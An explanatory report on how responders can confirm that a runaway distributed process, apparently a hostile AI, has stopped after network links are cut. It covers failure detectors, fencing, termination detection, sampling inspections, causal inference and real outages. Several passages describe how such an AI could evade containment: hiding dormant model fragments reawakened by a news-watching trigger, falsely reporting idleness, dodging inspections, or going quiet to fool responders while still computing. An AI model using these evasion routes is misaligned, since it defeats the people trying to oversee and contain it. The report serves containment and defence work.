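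2. An undecided system can always receive the next waiting message, perhaps after some other steps, and still be undecided. Otherwise, the outcome would at some point depend on one node's next step. If that node fell silent, the others would have to decide without it. But it might only be slow, and it could then take the step that leads to the opposite outcome.

Repeating the second step keeps the system undecided forever, even though every message arrives and no node crashes. The possibility of a crash is enough to rule out a guarantee that the system will decide.

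The theorem shows that every protocol for agreement between nodes has some unlucky sequence of delays that prevents a decision, not that agreement usually fails. The proof assumes that a node can't distinguish a dead partner from a slow one, and this assumption matters more to a responder than the conclusion. It also assumes that every message eventually arrives, so the theorem doesn't describe a partition. Fischer and colleagues wrote that agreement problems may still be solvable in practice, for example with realistic assumptions about timing. They also gave a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of the nodes are alive at the start and none dies while it runs.

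### Failure detectors

Working systems get around the theorem by guessing. In 1996, Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, worked out how good the guesses have to be. In their scheme, each node has a failure detector, a component that keeps a list of the nodes it suspects of having crashed. The detector may be wrong, and it can remove a node from the list later. They judged detectors by two properties, and the weakest detector they considered satisfies these versions:

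- Completeness: after some time, at least one working node permanently suspects every node that has crashed.
- Accuracy: after some time, there is at least one working node that no working node suspects.

This is enough for the nodes to reach agreement, provided a majority of them never crash. If the detector performs worse, the nodes may never decide, but they will not make conflicting decisions.

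A typical detector uses time-outs. Every node regularly sends the others a message that it is alive. If node P receives no message from node Q for too long, P adds Q to its list. If a message from Q then arrives, P takes Q off the list and waits longer before adding it again.

A shorter time-out detects a crash sooner but raises more false alarms. Suppose a node sends one message a second and the network loses 1 percent of them at random. A detector that suspects the node after two missing messages in a row will react to a crash within a few seconds, but it will raise eight or nine false alarms a day. Waiting for four missing messages adds two seconds and reduces the false alarms to about one every three years. Real losses come in bursts, so an actual detector would raise false alarms more often.

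During a partition, a detector of this kind soon suspects every node on the other side. It satisfies completeness because it suspects all the nodes there that have crashed, but it also suspects the healthy ones. Normally the detector corrects a mistake when a message arrives from the suspected node, but the cut blocks those messages. A monitoring screen may therefore show every Frankfurt node as "down" when the nodes are still running and only the links are cut.

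### Confirming a stop over a bad line

Suppose the responders keep one supervised telephone line between Frankfurt and Virginia, and it often fails. A technician in Frankfurt switches off the machines there and sends a message saying so. If the message arrives, the team in Virginia knows that the machines were off when the technician sent it, but the technician doesn't know whether it arrived. The team in Virginia can acknowledge it, but then they don't know whether the acknowledgement arrived.

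Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, or the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy might capture, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a short proof that no number of delivered messages is enough:

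1. With no messages delivered, the second general doesn't know about the plan, so zero messages are not enough.
2. Suppose $k$ messages are not enough, but $k+1$ are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if the last message gets lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and $k$ messages would have been enough, which is a contradiction.

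The proof applies to a plan in which both teams must switch off their machines together and neither will act without a guarantee that the other is acting too. One team can still learn that the other has finished from a single successful message, so a responder should look for plans that need only that confirmation. For example, both teams could agree before the cut to switch everything off at noon, whatever they hear from each other. Repeating a message also makes a misunderstanding very unlikely, though never impossible. Halpern and Moses point out that many practical systems can achieve weaker kinds of coordination, such as acting within a fixed time of each other.

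Even if the technician's message gets through, it may be out of date, because someone may have switched the Frankfurt machines back on since the technician sent it.

### Fencing

Isis, an early toolkit for building distributed systems, forced out any node that its detector suspected of having crashed, even if the node was still working. Chandra and Toueg note that this requires long time-outs, because each mistake removes a working node. The Isis time-out was more than 10 seconds.

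Many modern clusters (groups of machines that work as one system) switch off an unreachable node before another takes over its work. Engineers call this fencing, or STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head". Red Hat's *Fencing* explains that if the cluster simply assumed a silent node was down, two nodes might write to the same database and corrupt it. The usual method, power fencing, cuts the node's power. Fabric fencing instead cuts the node's access to the network or a shared disk but leaves it running, so a responder who wants to halt the node needs power fencing.

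Red Hat gives three rules for fencing devices:

- The device must not rely on the cluster's own network, because that network may be what has failed.
- At least one device must have a different power supply from the node. Otherwise, a power failure disables both, and the cluster can't tell a node without power from one without a network connection.
- The device must not need the node's cooperation. Logging in to a node and telling it to shut down is acceptable only for testing.

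GitHub's *Downtime last Saturday* (2012) describes an outage in which power-off commands depended on a failing network. GitHub kept its files on pairs of servers, one active and one on standby. On 22 December 2012, a fault during network maintenance blocked traffic between many of the servers for about a minute and a half. Servers that had lost contact with their partners sent commands to power them off and tried to take over, but some of the commands never arrived. When the network recovered, both servers in some pairs were set to act as the active one, and they powered each other off. GitHub's engineers then had to work out which server in each pair had the latest data, and the site stayed offline for more than five hours while they recovered every pair.

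After issuing a power-off command, the responder therefore needs confirmation from something other than the silent node, such as a reading from the power switch. According to SUSE's *Fencing and STONITH*, a cluster whose fencing attempt can't succeed may keep trying indefinitely while its other operations wait. The wait is inconvenient for users but much safer than assuming that the node is off.

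Fencing is standard practice. The software company SUSE supports only clusters that have at least one fencing device, and its *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster* (2026) recommends two or three for critical work. One option is a watchdog, a timer that resets the machine unless software keeps postponing the reset. Like a lease, a watchdog can act without a message from outside, but a hostile program that controls the machine could keep postponing the reset.

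Clusters often fence a node by rebooting it, which is fine for protecting a database but could restart a runaway program, so the responder should power the node off instead. The program must not have access to the power controls. If people in Virginia operate the power switches in Frankfurt, their control channel needs the same supervision as the telephone line. Fencing works only on machines that the responder knows about and has already connected to a fencing device.

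### Asking the process itself

If the process cooperates, software can establish that it has finished, but asking each node in turn whether it is idle is not enough. Suppose a checker asks Virginia, which replies that it is idle. Frankfurt then sends Virginia a new task, becomes idle, and replies that it is idle when the checker asks. Both replies were correct when they were sent, but the process is still running because the task is on its way to Virginia.

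Dijkstra and Scholten, in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, solved this in 1980 for work that starts on one machine and spreads as machines pass tasks to each other. Their method adds acknowledgements to the ordinary messages:

1. When an idle node receives a task, it remembers the sender as its parent and holds back the acknowledgement.
2. If it receives more tasks while it is still involved, it acknowledges them immediately.
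3. When it has finished its work and received acknowledgements for all the tasks it sent out, it acknowledges its parent's task and drops out.
4. When the first machine is idle and has received all its acknowledgements, the whole computation is over.

The held-back acknowledgements link the participating nodes in a tree rooted at the first machine. Shankar (2018) bases his account on this tree in *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations*. If Virginia gives Frankfurt a task and Frankfurt passes part of it to São Paulo, Frankfurt can't acknowledge Virginia's task until São Paulo has finished. A cut between Frankfurt and São Paulo would leave Virginia waiting forever, even if both other machines had stopped. The method avoids reporting too early that the process has stopped, but after a cut it may never report it at all.

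Chandy and Lamport published a more general method in 1985, which records a snapshot of a whole system while it runs. One node records its own state and sends a special message called a marker along each of its outgoing connections. Every other node does the same when it receives its first marker. After recording its state, each node also records the messages that arrive on each incoming connection until a marker arrives on that connection. In the earlier example, Virginia would record that it was idle and then record Frankfurt's task as a message in transit, so the snapshot would show unfinished work. The method assumes that each connection delivers messages in order.

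A snapshot is slightly out of date by the time anyone has assembled it, but this doesn't matter for termination. If every node is idle and no message is in transit, nothing inside the system can restart the work. Markers can't cross a cut, so no snapshot can cover both sides. Cooperating nodes in Frankfurt can still take a snapshot of their own region, and the cut prevents messages from Virginia from restarting work there.

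Both methods depend on nodes following the rules. A hostile copy can acknowledge a task early or falsely report that it is idle, and an unlisted copy doesn't report at all. The methods are useful to an operator who has lost track of an ordinary job, but a responder dealing with an uncooperative process needs evidence that doesn't come from the process itself.

### Physical evidence

Computation uses electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, and it happens on machines that people can inspect.

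| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Whether a building, rack or machine is using electricity | A few machines within a large load; equipment with a battery or an unmetered supply |
| Heat | Whether equipment is running, even if someone has tampered with the meters | Small loads, and machines that started only moments ago |
| Inspection on site | Which machines are there and which are on | Machines in rooms nobody visited; programs that hide from the list of running software |
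| Disk examination | Whether a known program is stored on a machine | Encrypted or altered copies, files split between machines, backups elsewhere, and programs held only in memory |

Power readings are most useful when everything should be off. If a technician has disconnected the grid supply, the generators and the batteries, any remaining current needs an explanation. The readings are much less useful when other customers' machines stay on. If a data centre draws 30 megawatts and its meters are accurate to within 1 percent, the possible error is 300 kilowatts, enough to hide 30 AI servers that use 10 kilowatts each. Metering each rack separately would greatly reduce this error. A fall in power also doesn't prove that a program has stopped, because a model uses less electricity while it waits for requests.

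Research on verifying AI computation offers further tools, though mainly for enforcing agreements between governments. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes classifying workloads from external measurements, so that inspectors could tell what kind of computation a data centre was doing without reading its data. The paper lists this among the data centre controls that get its highest readiness grade, which means there are no technological hurdles to introducing them. The grade does not measure error rates. A classifier might distinguish training from answering requests, but it could fail to tell a runaway model that is answering requests from a legitimate one doing the same.

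The paper gives its lowest grade to monitoring personal computers and to monitoring AI work with software, which it warns may be easier to subvert. It also suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to verify that a chip factory has closed. That is easier than a responder's usual task because the whole factory stops, whereas a responder may have to show that one program has stopped in a building that runs many others.

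Inspectors on site should not trust the machine's own list of running programs, because a program that controls the operating system can remove itself from the list. Instead, they can copy the contents of the machine's memory with separate equipment, or turn the machine off and read its disks on a clean computer. If they do both, they should copy the memory first, since turning off the power erases most memory. The Code Red worm existed only in memory, so an inspector who looked only at the disks of an infected machine could have missed it.

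Examining disks is also slow. At 500 megabytes per second, reading 10 terabytes takes about five and a half hours. If 100,000 machines each have that much storage, 100 reading stations working around the clock would need about 230 days. A responder who can't wait that long has to examine a sample.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose inspectors choose 300 machines at random from a region with 100,000 and find no copy of the process. The calculation is the same as for 300 failed tests of a link, so they can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1,000 machines, or 1 percent, are running the process. The true number may well be zero, but they can't confirm that from this sample.

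The calculation assumes that the inspectors recognise every live copy they examine. If the test detects only a fraction $s$ of them, and the inspectors examine $n$ machines, the upper limit on the share of machines running the process becomes approximately

$$\frac{3}{ns}$$

A test that detects half of the live copies doubles the limit, to about 2 percent or 2,000 machines. The inspectors can estimate $s$ by secretly running harmless copies of the program on a few machines and counting how many the test detects, although the real program may be harder to detect.

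Ruling out smaller numbers of live copies requires much larger samples. The next table shows how many of the 100,000 machines the inspectors must examine to rule out different numbers of live copies with 95 percent confidence, assuming the test is perfect and they find none.

| Live copies to rule out | Machines to examine |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 300 |
| 100 or more | 2,950 |
| 10 or more | 25,900 |
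| Even one | 95,000 |

Whether a limit of 1,000 is good enough depends on the process. For a spam sender, a drop from 50,000 machines to fewer than 1,000 would be a great success. But if the program can copy itself and the number of copies doubles every six hours, a single surviving copy will become more than 1,000 after 60 hours. The responder therefore needs to know that a self-copying process is gone, and sampling can show only that it has become rare.

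The sample must also be random. If the inspectors choose machines near the door, or those whose owners volunteer, the formula doesn't apply. The limit doesn't cover machines missing from the inventory, because they can't be selected. A program that can still move between machines in the region might leave one when it detects an inspection and return afterwards. Freezing the region's internal network during the inspection, or examining all 300 machines at once, would make this harder.

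Inspectors often have a good idea of where to look, such as on machines that exchanged data with the Frankfurt copy before the cut. They should examine these machines in addition to the random sample, but keep the two results separate. Finding nothing on the suspected machines is encouraging, but the random sample covers machines that nobody suspected.

### Dormant copies

A dormant copy is doing little or nothing but could start again. It may be waiting for a date, a message or the return of the network, or it may be a file on a backup disk. Power meters, heat cameras and lists of running programs test for activity, so they can't find it. For these tests, $s$ in the sampling formula is close to zero, so the upper limit rises until it includes every machine in the region, and examining more machines with the same test doesn't help.

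An observer who measured only spam might have thought Srizbi had stopped running just after the McColo disconnection, or that Emotet had during its quiet months in 2022.

Gruetzemacher describes a more elaborate possibility, in which an AI splits its model file into pieces before it is contained and hides them on many consumer devices. It also leaves behind a program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing their measures, the program sends the hidden model a prompt that the AI wrote in advance, and the AI starts running again across the devices. Gruetzemacher concedes that running a model this way might be extremely slow. The AI would also need access to a large number of devices. However, the monitoring program could be tiny, and an activity test would probably not detect it.

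His framework largely leaves verification out of scope, but verification is the hardest part of the work when a copy is dormant. A responder can be right that the process has halted and still see it return the next day, so any finding that it has stopped should state the period in which inspectors saw no activity. If a copy wakes for a minute each week, two days of observation will probably miss it.

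To find dormant copies, inspectors have to search the machines' storage. A large model file is hard to miss if it is unencrypted and in one piece, but a small program is much easier to hide. Inspectors can also run a copied disk on an isolated computer, set its clock forward and simulate the network's return to see whether a dormant program starts. However, they have to guess what would trigger it, and a program that detects the test may stay dormant. Reconnecting a few real machines as a trial has the same weakness.

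Erasing a machine and reinstalling its software from trusted media removes the need to find the copy first. This works only if the installation files are clean, the program hasn't altered the machine's built-in software, and nobody restores an infected backup. Gruetzemacher considers replacing all the network and computing equipment. He thinks this would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but he doubts anyone would do it short of an almost existential disaster.

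## Showing that the cut caused the stop

Suppose a responder cuts the Frankfurt data centre's links at 2:37 pm. Technicians find no remaining path, and inspectors establish that the program there stopped at 3:10 pm. The stop could still be a coincidence, because programs also stop when nobody has touched the network.

### How often the process stops anyway

Suppose the program stops by itself once every 30 days on average, and that such a stop is equally likely at any moment. The chance that it stops at least once within $t$ days is then

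$$1 - e^{-t/30}$$

The probability of a chance stop is 0.14 percent within one hour and 3.3 percent within one day. A chance stop within an hour of the cut is therefore very unlikely, but about one in 30 cuts that had no effect would still be followed by a chance stop within a day.

A coincidental stop becomes more likely as responders make more attempts. If they make twenty separate one-day attempts and none of the cuts has any effect, there is still a 49 percent chance that a stop follows at least one of them. A report that describes only that attempt will make a useless method look effective. Responders can prevent this by logging every attempt before they know its result.

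The responder should also choose the time window before the cut, since almost any stop looks prompt if someone sets the window afterwards. The window can start well after the cut. In the earlier example of a 24-hour lease, a cut at noon should stop the Frankfurt copy between 11 a.m. and noon the next day. A stop in that hour is about as hard to explain by chance as a stop within an hour of the cut, because both windows are the same length. The responder needs to know when the process stopped, so a one-hour window won't work if inspectors look only once a day.

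The base rate is an estimate. If the records cover 90 days and show three stops, the true average could plausibly be anything from one stop in 10 days to one in 145, so the chance of a coincidental stop within a day after the cut is between 0.7 and 9 percent.

Stops are also more common at some times than others. Many computers run backups and other scheduled jobs exactly on the hour, so if a responder cuts the links at 3:00, a crash caused by a backup may be mistaken for an effect of the cut. A time such as 2:37 is better. In an emergency, networks are overloaded and worried staff restart machines, so the base rate of stops from a quiet month may be much too low.

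### How probable it is that the cut works

A 3.3 percent chance of coincidence doesn't mean that the cut works with 96.7 percent probability. That also depends on how likely the cut was to work in the first place. Let $W$ mean that the cut works on this process, and $S$ that the process stops within the window. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the cut works, given that the process stopped:

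$$P(W \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(S \mid W)\,P(W) + P(S \mid \text{not } W)\,P(\text{not } W)}$$

Suppose the responder initially gives the cut a 30 percent chance of working, and thinks that a cut that works has a 90 percent chance of stopping the process within the window. For the one-day window, the result is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.033 \times 0.7} \approx 0.92$$

The table gives the results for other windows and for a more sceptical responder, who starts at 5 percent.

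| Process stops within | Chance of coincidence | Probability that the cut works, starting from 30% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.14% | 99.6% | 97% |
| One day | 3.3% | 92% | 59% |
| One week | 21% | 65% | 19% |

If the process is still running after a day, the 30 percent falls to about 4 percent.

The responder should base the starting figure on what they know about the process. A lockstep computation spread across the cut is almost certain to stall, so the figure could be well above 30 percent. For independent copies that need nothing from outside, it might be one in a thousand. In that case, even a stop within an hour would raise the figure only to 39 percent, and the responder should look hard for another cause.

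The 90 percent figure has to cover the same period of time as the chance of coincidence. If a process should take a week to run out of assigned work, a stop in the first hour is little evidence that running out of work caused it.

### Estimating what would have happened without the cut

This calculation compares the cut only with chance. On the day of an emergency, many other things happen that could stop a program, and they don't happen at random. To rule them out, the responder has to estimate what the program would have done if nobody had cut the links.

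The simplest way to show that the cut caused the stop is to compare the disconnected region with one that stayed connected. Suppose the copies in Frankfurt and Singapore each complete 1,000 tasks an hour. After Frankfurt is cut off, it completes 100 and Singapore completes 800. Something else seems to have slowed the program everywhere by a fifth, so the cut probably reduced Frankfurt's rate from 800 to 100. A different activity in the same place can also serve as the comparison. After the McColo disconnection, Clayton compared spam with ordinary email at one provider, where spam collapsed and ordinary email did not.

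The comparison fails if the cut affects the other region too. If Singapore slowed down because it needed data from Frankfurt, the comparison understates the cut's effect. If Singapore took over Frankfurt's work, its output rose and the comparison overstates the effect. The spam botnet Cutwail probably gained customers this way when its rivals lost their servers.

Without a comparison region, a responder can use the process's own past. An interrupted time series needs many measurements before and after the cut, and fits a line to each part:

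$$Y_t = a + bt + cD_t + d\,(t - t_0)\,D_t + \text{error}$$

Here $Y_t$ is the activity at time $t$, $t_0$ is the time of the cut, and $D_t$ is 0 before the cut and 1 after it. The number $b$ is the trend before the cut, $c$ is the jump at the cut, and $d$ is the change in trend.

Suppose responders cut a botnet's links at noon, when it is sending 10,000 messages an hour, and at 4 pm it is sending 6,000. If its output had already been falling by 1,000 an hour all morning, the same 40 percent drop would have happened without the cut, and both $c$ and $d$ would be zero.

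The method can't separate the effect of the cut from the effect of anything else that happened at noon. A daily rise and fall in activity can also look like an effect of the cut, so the series should cover several full days. Neighbouring readings tend to be similar, so 100 hourly readings contain much less information than 100 independent ones.

A synthetic control combines the two approaches. Economists use it to study policies that affect only one state or country. The responder looks for a weighted mix of untouched regions that followed Frankfurt closely before the cut, perhaps 60 percent Paris and 40 percent Stockholm. The estimated effect is the gap between Frankfurt and the mix afterwards:

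$$Y_{\text{Frankfurt},t} - \left(0.6\,Y_{\text{Paris},t} + 0.4\,Y_{\text{Stockholm},t}\right)$$

To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the responder repeats the calculation for each untouched region as if it had been the one cut off. With 19 untouched regions, Frankfurt's gap would be the largest of the 20 by chance about one time in 20. The method needs a long record from before the cut. With many regions and a short record, some mix will match Frankfurt by accident and then drift away from it even if the cut had no effect. As with a single comparison region, the result can also be misleading if work moves from Frankfurt to Paris.

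### Cutting in random order

When responders can't cut off every region at once, they can choose the order at random, which makes the operation an experiment. Suppose they isolate five regions one at a time, and the process stops in the regions in that same order. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so if the cuts had no effect, the chance of a match would be 1 in 120, or 0.8 percent. With four regions it would be 1 in 24, and with three, 1 in 6.

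This calculation doesn't need a base rate, and it holds even if the regions influence each other, as long as the cuts have no effect. The lottery matters because a planned order may follow something that also affects when each region stops. For example, if responders start with the region where the outbreak began, the process may also stop on its own there first. The order of the stops could then match the order of the cuts exactly, even if the cuts had no effect.

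The delay between each cut and the stop that follows is evidence too, along with the order of the stops. If each of the five regions stops within an hour of its own cut, the evidence that the cuts caused the stops is far stronger than if all five stop a week later in the right order.

The main danger is that the process keeps running in the last region while the responders work through the others, and a program that detects the pattern could move before they reach it. Choosing the order by lottery makes sense when no region is more urgent than the rest. If one region contains a hospital network under attack, the responders should start there and accept weaker evidence.

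### Switching the link back on

If the process stops when the link goes down, resumes when the link comes back and stops again at the next cut, coincidence would have to explain all three changes. Few other causes would switch on and off with the link. An unplanned test of this kind occurred when McColo briefly regained a connection and its bots began sending spam again.

Reconnecting the network is an informative test because the system may start running again, but that could also restart the harm. Even a short reconnection could allow a copy of the system to spread, deliver waiting instructions or renew a lease. Simulating the network's return, as in the search for dormant copies, is safer but less conclusive.

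A process that stays dead after reconnection is much weaker evidence about what caused the stop than one that resumes, because a cut can cause a stop that restoring the link doesn't reverse. The cut may have crashed the process permanently, or the process's lease may have expired with nobody left to issue a new one.

### Accidental outages as tests

Responders can learn a lot before they cut anything, because the links have probably failed before. They can compare how the process behaved during those outages with how it behaved during similar hours when the links were working.

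Suppose the link between Frankfurt and Virginia has failed 12 times for an hour or more. For each failure, an analyst picks four ordinary hours for comparison, at the same time of day and on the same weekday, from the two weeks before and the two weeks after. The process stopped during 9 of the 12 outages (75 percent) and 2 of the 48 ordinary hours (4 percent), so it seems to need the link. The 75 percent can replace the guess of 90 percent in Bayes' rule, but with only 12 outages, the true figure could be anywhere from about 47 to 91 percent.

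The analyst needs records from inside Frankfurt, because every outage would look like a stop to an observer in Virginia. Accidental outages are usually shorter than a deliberate cut and leave other links working, so a process that survived them all may still stop during a week of complete isolation. If the process stopped in every outage, it would probably stop again in a deliberate cut, unless someone has since redesigned it.

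Outages can also show where a hidden operator works. In June 2025, Israel struck Iran, and Iran lost most of its internet access. UK Defence Journal had been tracking a group of X accounts that posed as Scottish supporters of independence. All of them stopped posting during the blackout and resumed only after connectivity returned. *The Bot Network Collapse That Exposed Iran’s Influence Operation*, by Cyabra, a company that sells software for detecting disinformation, describes the same silence in a larger network. Cyabra judged that 26 percent of the profiles discussing Scottish independence were fake.

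A single silence could have other causes. The June 2025 blackout coincided with air strikes, which could have cut the operators' power or sent them home. Cyabra found that the accounts came back after 16 days promoting pro-Iranian messages, so their managers may have used the pause to change plans. But accounts fell silent again when Iran shut down the internet during protests in January 2026, this time without air strikes. This repeated silence is the evidence that the operators depended on the Iranian network. UK Defence Journal independently confirmed that people in Iran were running a cluster of the accounts, using location data that X published between the two shutdowns.

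Kazakhstan's internet shutdown in January 2022 was a test of a distributed computation. Bitcoin miners are computers around the world that compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared record, and many were in Kazakhstan. The authorities cut off the internet on 5 January during protests over energy prices. By the next day, the computing power of major mining pools, which combine miners' efforts, was about 14 percent lower than late on 4 January, according to Inquirer's *Bitcoin network power drops as Kazakhstan shutdown hits crypto miners*. The researcher Alex de Vries told Fortune (2022) that Kazakhstan must account for at least 12 percent of world production and might approach the 18 percent estimated by Cambridge researchers.

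The timing fits, but estimates of Bitcoin's computing power are noisy. Miners find about 144 blocks a day, and that count typically varies by about 8 percent by chance, so a one-day drop of 14 percent would be only mildly surprising. Figures that pools calculate from their members' work are more precise. Neither kind of figure shows whether the Kazakh machines stopped computing or only stopped delivering results.

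Internet Society reports that access seemed to return partly for a few hours each day before the authorities cut it again, until the shutdown ended on 10 January. If the pools' computing power rose and fell with access, that would be much stronger evidence than a single drop that the network was the cause.

### Other things that could have stopped it

A power failure can take down the link and the process together. Cloudflare's *Radar Bulletin* reported in a review of 2023 that many internet disruptions blamed on weather were really power outages. The distinction matters for Bitcoin mining, which uses huge amounts of electricity. During a blackout of several days in one heavy mining region, about a quarter of the Bitcoin network's computing power disappeared, and anyone who looked only at the region's dead internet links could have blamed them for the loss.

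*Down for Failure* (2019) proposes a way to distinguish power failures and network faults from outside the affected region. A power failure should affect customers of every internet provider in a region about equally, while a network fault usually affects only some providers. The method therefore reports a power failure only when all the providers lose customers together. The paper acknowledges that a nationwide blackout or a break in a shared undersea cable would look the same. A responder's cut is meant to disconnect every provider, so if it succeeds, this method will classify it as a power failure. Someone inside the region can tell the difference more easily by reading the power meters and checking whether unrelated machines in the same building kept running.

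The crisis may also have been ending anyway. In the worm model used in *Internet Quarantine*, new infections peak when half of the vulnerable machines are infected, then decline even if nobody acts, because fewer vulnerable machines are left to infect. Officials are most likely to approve a drastic measure near the peak, when the news is worst, so new infections will tend to fall afterwards even if the measure was useless. An interrupted time series helps only if it allows for this curve. A straight line fitted to the rising half predicts that new infections will keep climbing, and the whole gap between that prediction and the actual count is then wrongly attributed to the cut.

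While one team cuts links, others usually install patches, cancel passwords and switch off servers. During the Morris worm, administrators disconnected and patched their machines over the same two days, so nobody can say exactly how much disconnection contributed. If there are eight similar regions, responders could separate the effects by cutting the links in two, patching machines in two others, doing both in another two and leaving the last two alone for a few hours. But few officials would want to defend leaving two regions unprotected. It is more realistic to record the exact time of every measure in every region. Accidental differences, such as a patch that arrived late in one city, can then serve as comparisons.

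Sometimes the process brings down the link, as the runaway updates did on the ARPANET in 1980. A monitor that judges a link by its traffic can also report a working link as failed when the process stops, if the process produced most of the traffic.

A program might also deliberately stop sending messages when it detects the cut, while it keeps computing. None of the designs above can expose this, because the cut does cause the silence. The untouched regions stay active, the isolated ones go quiet in the expected order, and activity resumes when the link returns. The designs identify the cause of a change in whatever the responder measured. If the responder measured messages, the designs show that the cut stopped the messages, but not that it stopped the computation.

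A hostile program could stop its visible activity after a measure that had no effect on it, so that responders credit that measure with the stop and restore the network links. Keeping the timing of each measure secret would make this harder.

### Telling a shutdown from an accident

An accidental outage makes a good test because its timing is unrelated to the process. Deliberate government shutdowns usually happen during a crisis, and the crisis may stop the process by itself. An analyst who uses past outages therefore has to separate the accidents from the deliberate cuts, but governments often don't admit that a cut was deliberate.

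Bischof and colleagues compared 219 national shutdowns with 714 spontaneous outages between January 2018 and August 2021. Both tended to occur in countries that were poorer and more authoritarian than average, so these traits did little to distinguish shutdowns from outages. The spontaneous outages may have occurred there because governments had invested less in the network.

Political events distinguished shutdowns from spontaneous outages much better. The chance of a shutdown was 0.1 percent on a day without an election and 1.6 percent on election day. It was 0.9 percent on days with protests and 29 percent on days with coups, although the data included only seven coups. Spontaneous outages were about as common on election days as on other days. Some of this contrast may come from how people classify outages, since an outage on election day attracts reporters who look for a government order.

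Shutdowns also tend to follow the clock. The table uses the events that IODA measured, of which 182 were shutdowns.

| Feature | Shutdowns | Spontaneous outages |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 5.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Duration is a multiple of 30 minutes | Over 55% | 15% |
| Starts on the hour or half hour | 87% | 40% |
| Median time until the country's next such event | 1 day | 39 days |
| Drop visible in all three IODA signals | 94.5% | 55% |

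Each of these clues is fairly weak on its own. About one in five events on IODA's list was a shutdown, so about 20 percent is a reasonable starting probability that an unexplained outage was a shutdown. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to 36 percent if the outage began on the hour or half hour, to 67 percent if it also lasted a multiple of 30 minutes, and to 78 percent if all three signals dropped as well.

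These results are probably too high, because the calculation treats the clues as independent. Myanmar, Syria and Iraq accounted for 143 of the 182 shutdowns. Myanmar's military rulers switched off the internet every night at midnight for weeks, and Syria switched it off on the mornings of school exams. The regular times therefore reflect the habits of a few governments, and a one-off shutdown elsewhere may not start at such a regular time.

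The last clue has since become less reliable. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* cites a comparison showing that operators withdrew routes during Iran's 2019 shutdown but not during those in 2025 or 2026. An analyst who waits for all three signals to drop would mistake the later shutdowns for accidents.

The shutdown of 28 February 2026 shows how the clues can conflict. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* notes that it began at about 07:00 UTC, or 10:30 in Tehran. The round time and the intact routes suggest a government order. But American and Israeli military operations were under way, and bombs can damage cables and power stations at any time, including on the half hour.

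### How often undersea cables fail

Undersea cables fail so often that someone looking for a broken one can usually find it. *Is It Sabotage?* (Stronge, 2025) reports an average of 199 faults a year from 2010 to 2023, with little variation, based on industry repair records. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, counted more than 170 repairs in 2025, according to ITU's *Submarine cable resilience*.

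At 199 faults a year, the chance that at least one cable fails somewhere in the world on a given day is 42 percent. Over three days it is about 80 percent. If a program stops unexpectedly and an analyst searches the news for a cable break to explain it, the search will often find one even if no break caused the stop. The chance that one particular cable fails on a given day is only about 0.1 percent, assuming some 500 cable systems with equal risks. A responder who names the cable in advance therefore has much better evidence that the cut caused the stop.

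Most cable faults are accidents. ICPC's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) attributes 70 to 80 percent to accidental human activity, mainly fishing and ships' anchors. Pierre Thévenin, an expert on the law of the sea interviewed by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, attributes 86 percent of repairs to anchoring and fishing accidents. ICPC puts deliberate damage and cases where nobody can verify the intent at less than 1 percent of faults combined, which would be no more than two cables a year.

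### The disputed Baltic cases

That low rate is a reasonable starting point for a random fault, but the recent Baltic cases may not be random. Several ships have dragged anchors across cables there since October 2023, some for 90 kilometres or more, and many politicians suspect Russia.

A cluster of cable breaks suggests that something has changed, but the change could be an increase in badly run ships. American officials have blamed some of the breaks on inexperienced crews and poorly maintained vessels, according to a newspaper report that Stronge cites. Russia's use of old tankers to avoid sanctions could produce a run of accidents without any order to cut cables. The German Marshall Fund's *Tensions Under the Baltic Sea* argues that a run of accidents became statistically less likely as the incidents multiplied, but that doesn't follow from the number of incidents alone.

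Andres Vosman, a former deputy head of Estonia's foreign intelligence service, also thinks the breaks were a coincidence. He points out in LRT's *Former intel official* (2026) that Russia's exports depend on a calm Baltic, though he doesn't rule out that one part of the Russian state acted without telling another. The Record's *Questions grow over whether Baltic Sea cable damage was sabotage or accidental* describes critics who see the repeated breaks as a pattern of behaviour. These general arguments don't settle whether the breaks were a coincidence, so the evidence from each ship matters more.

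| Ship and date | Damage | Evidence about intent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newnew Polar Bear, October 2023 | A gas pipeline and telecommunications cables | A broken anchor near the pipeline came from the ship | Hong Kong prosecutors dropped the damage charge in November 2026 |
| Yi Peng 3, November 2024 | Two telecommunications cables | Investigators could not decide between two explanations | A Swedish inquiry found no proof of intent |
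| Eagle S, December 2024 | One power cable and four telecommunications cables | A court found that the anchor's securing mechanism had failed | Dismissed in October 2025; revived on appeal in August 2026 |
| Fitburg, December 2025 | Two telecommunications cables | The securing mechanism worked, and the ship kept going after a warning | Two crew members convicted in November 2026; the captain plans to appeal |

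The Newnew Polar Bear case ended without a decision on the evidence. Prosecutors could not reach several witnesses in mainland China, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong drops case against Chinese sea captain over Baltic pipeline damage*. PortNews' *Hong Kong drops Baltic gas pipeline damage charge against Chinese boxship captain* notes that dropping the charge was not an acquittal. The captain paid a HK$4,000 fine (about US$510) for two safety offences.

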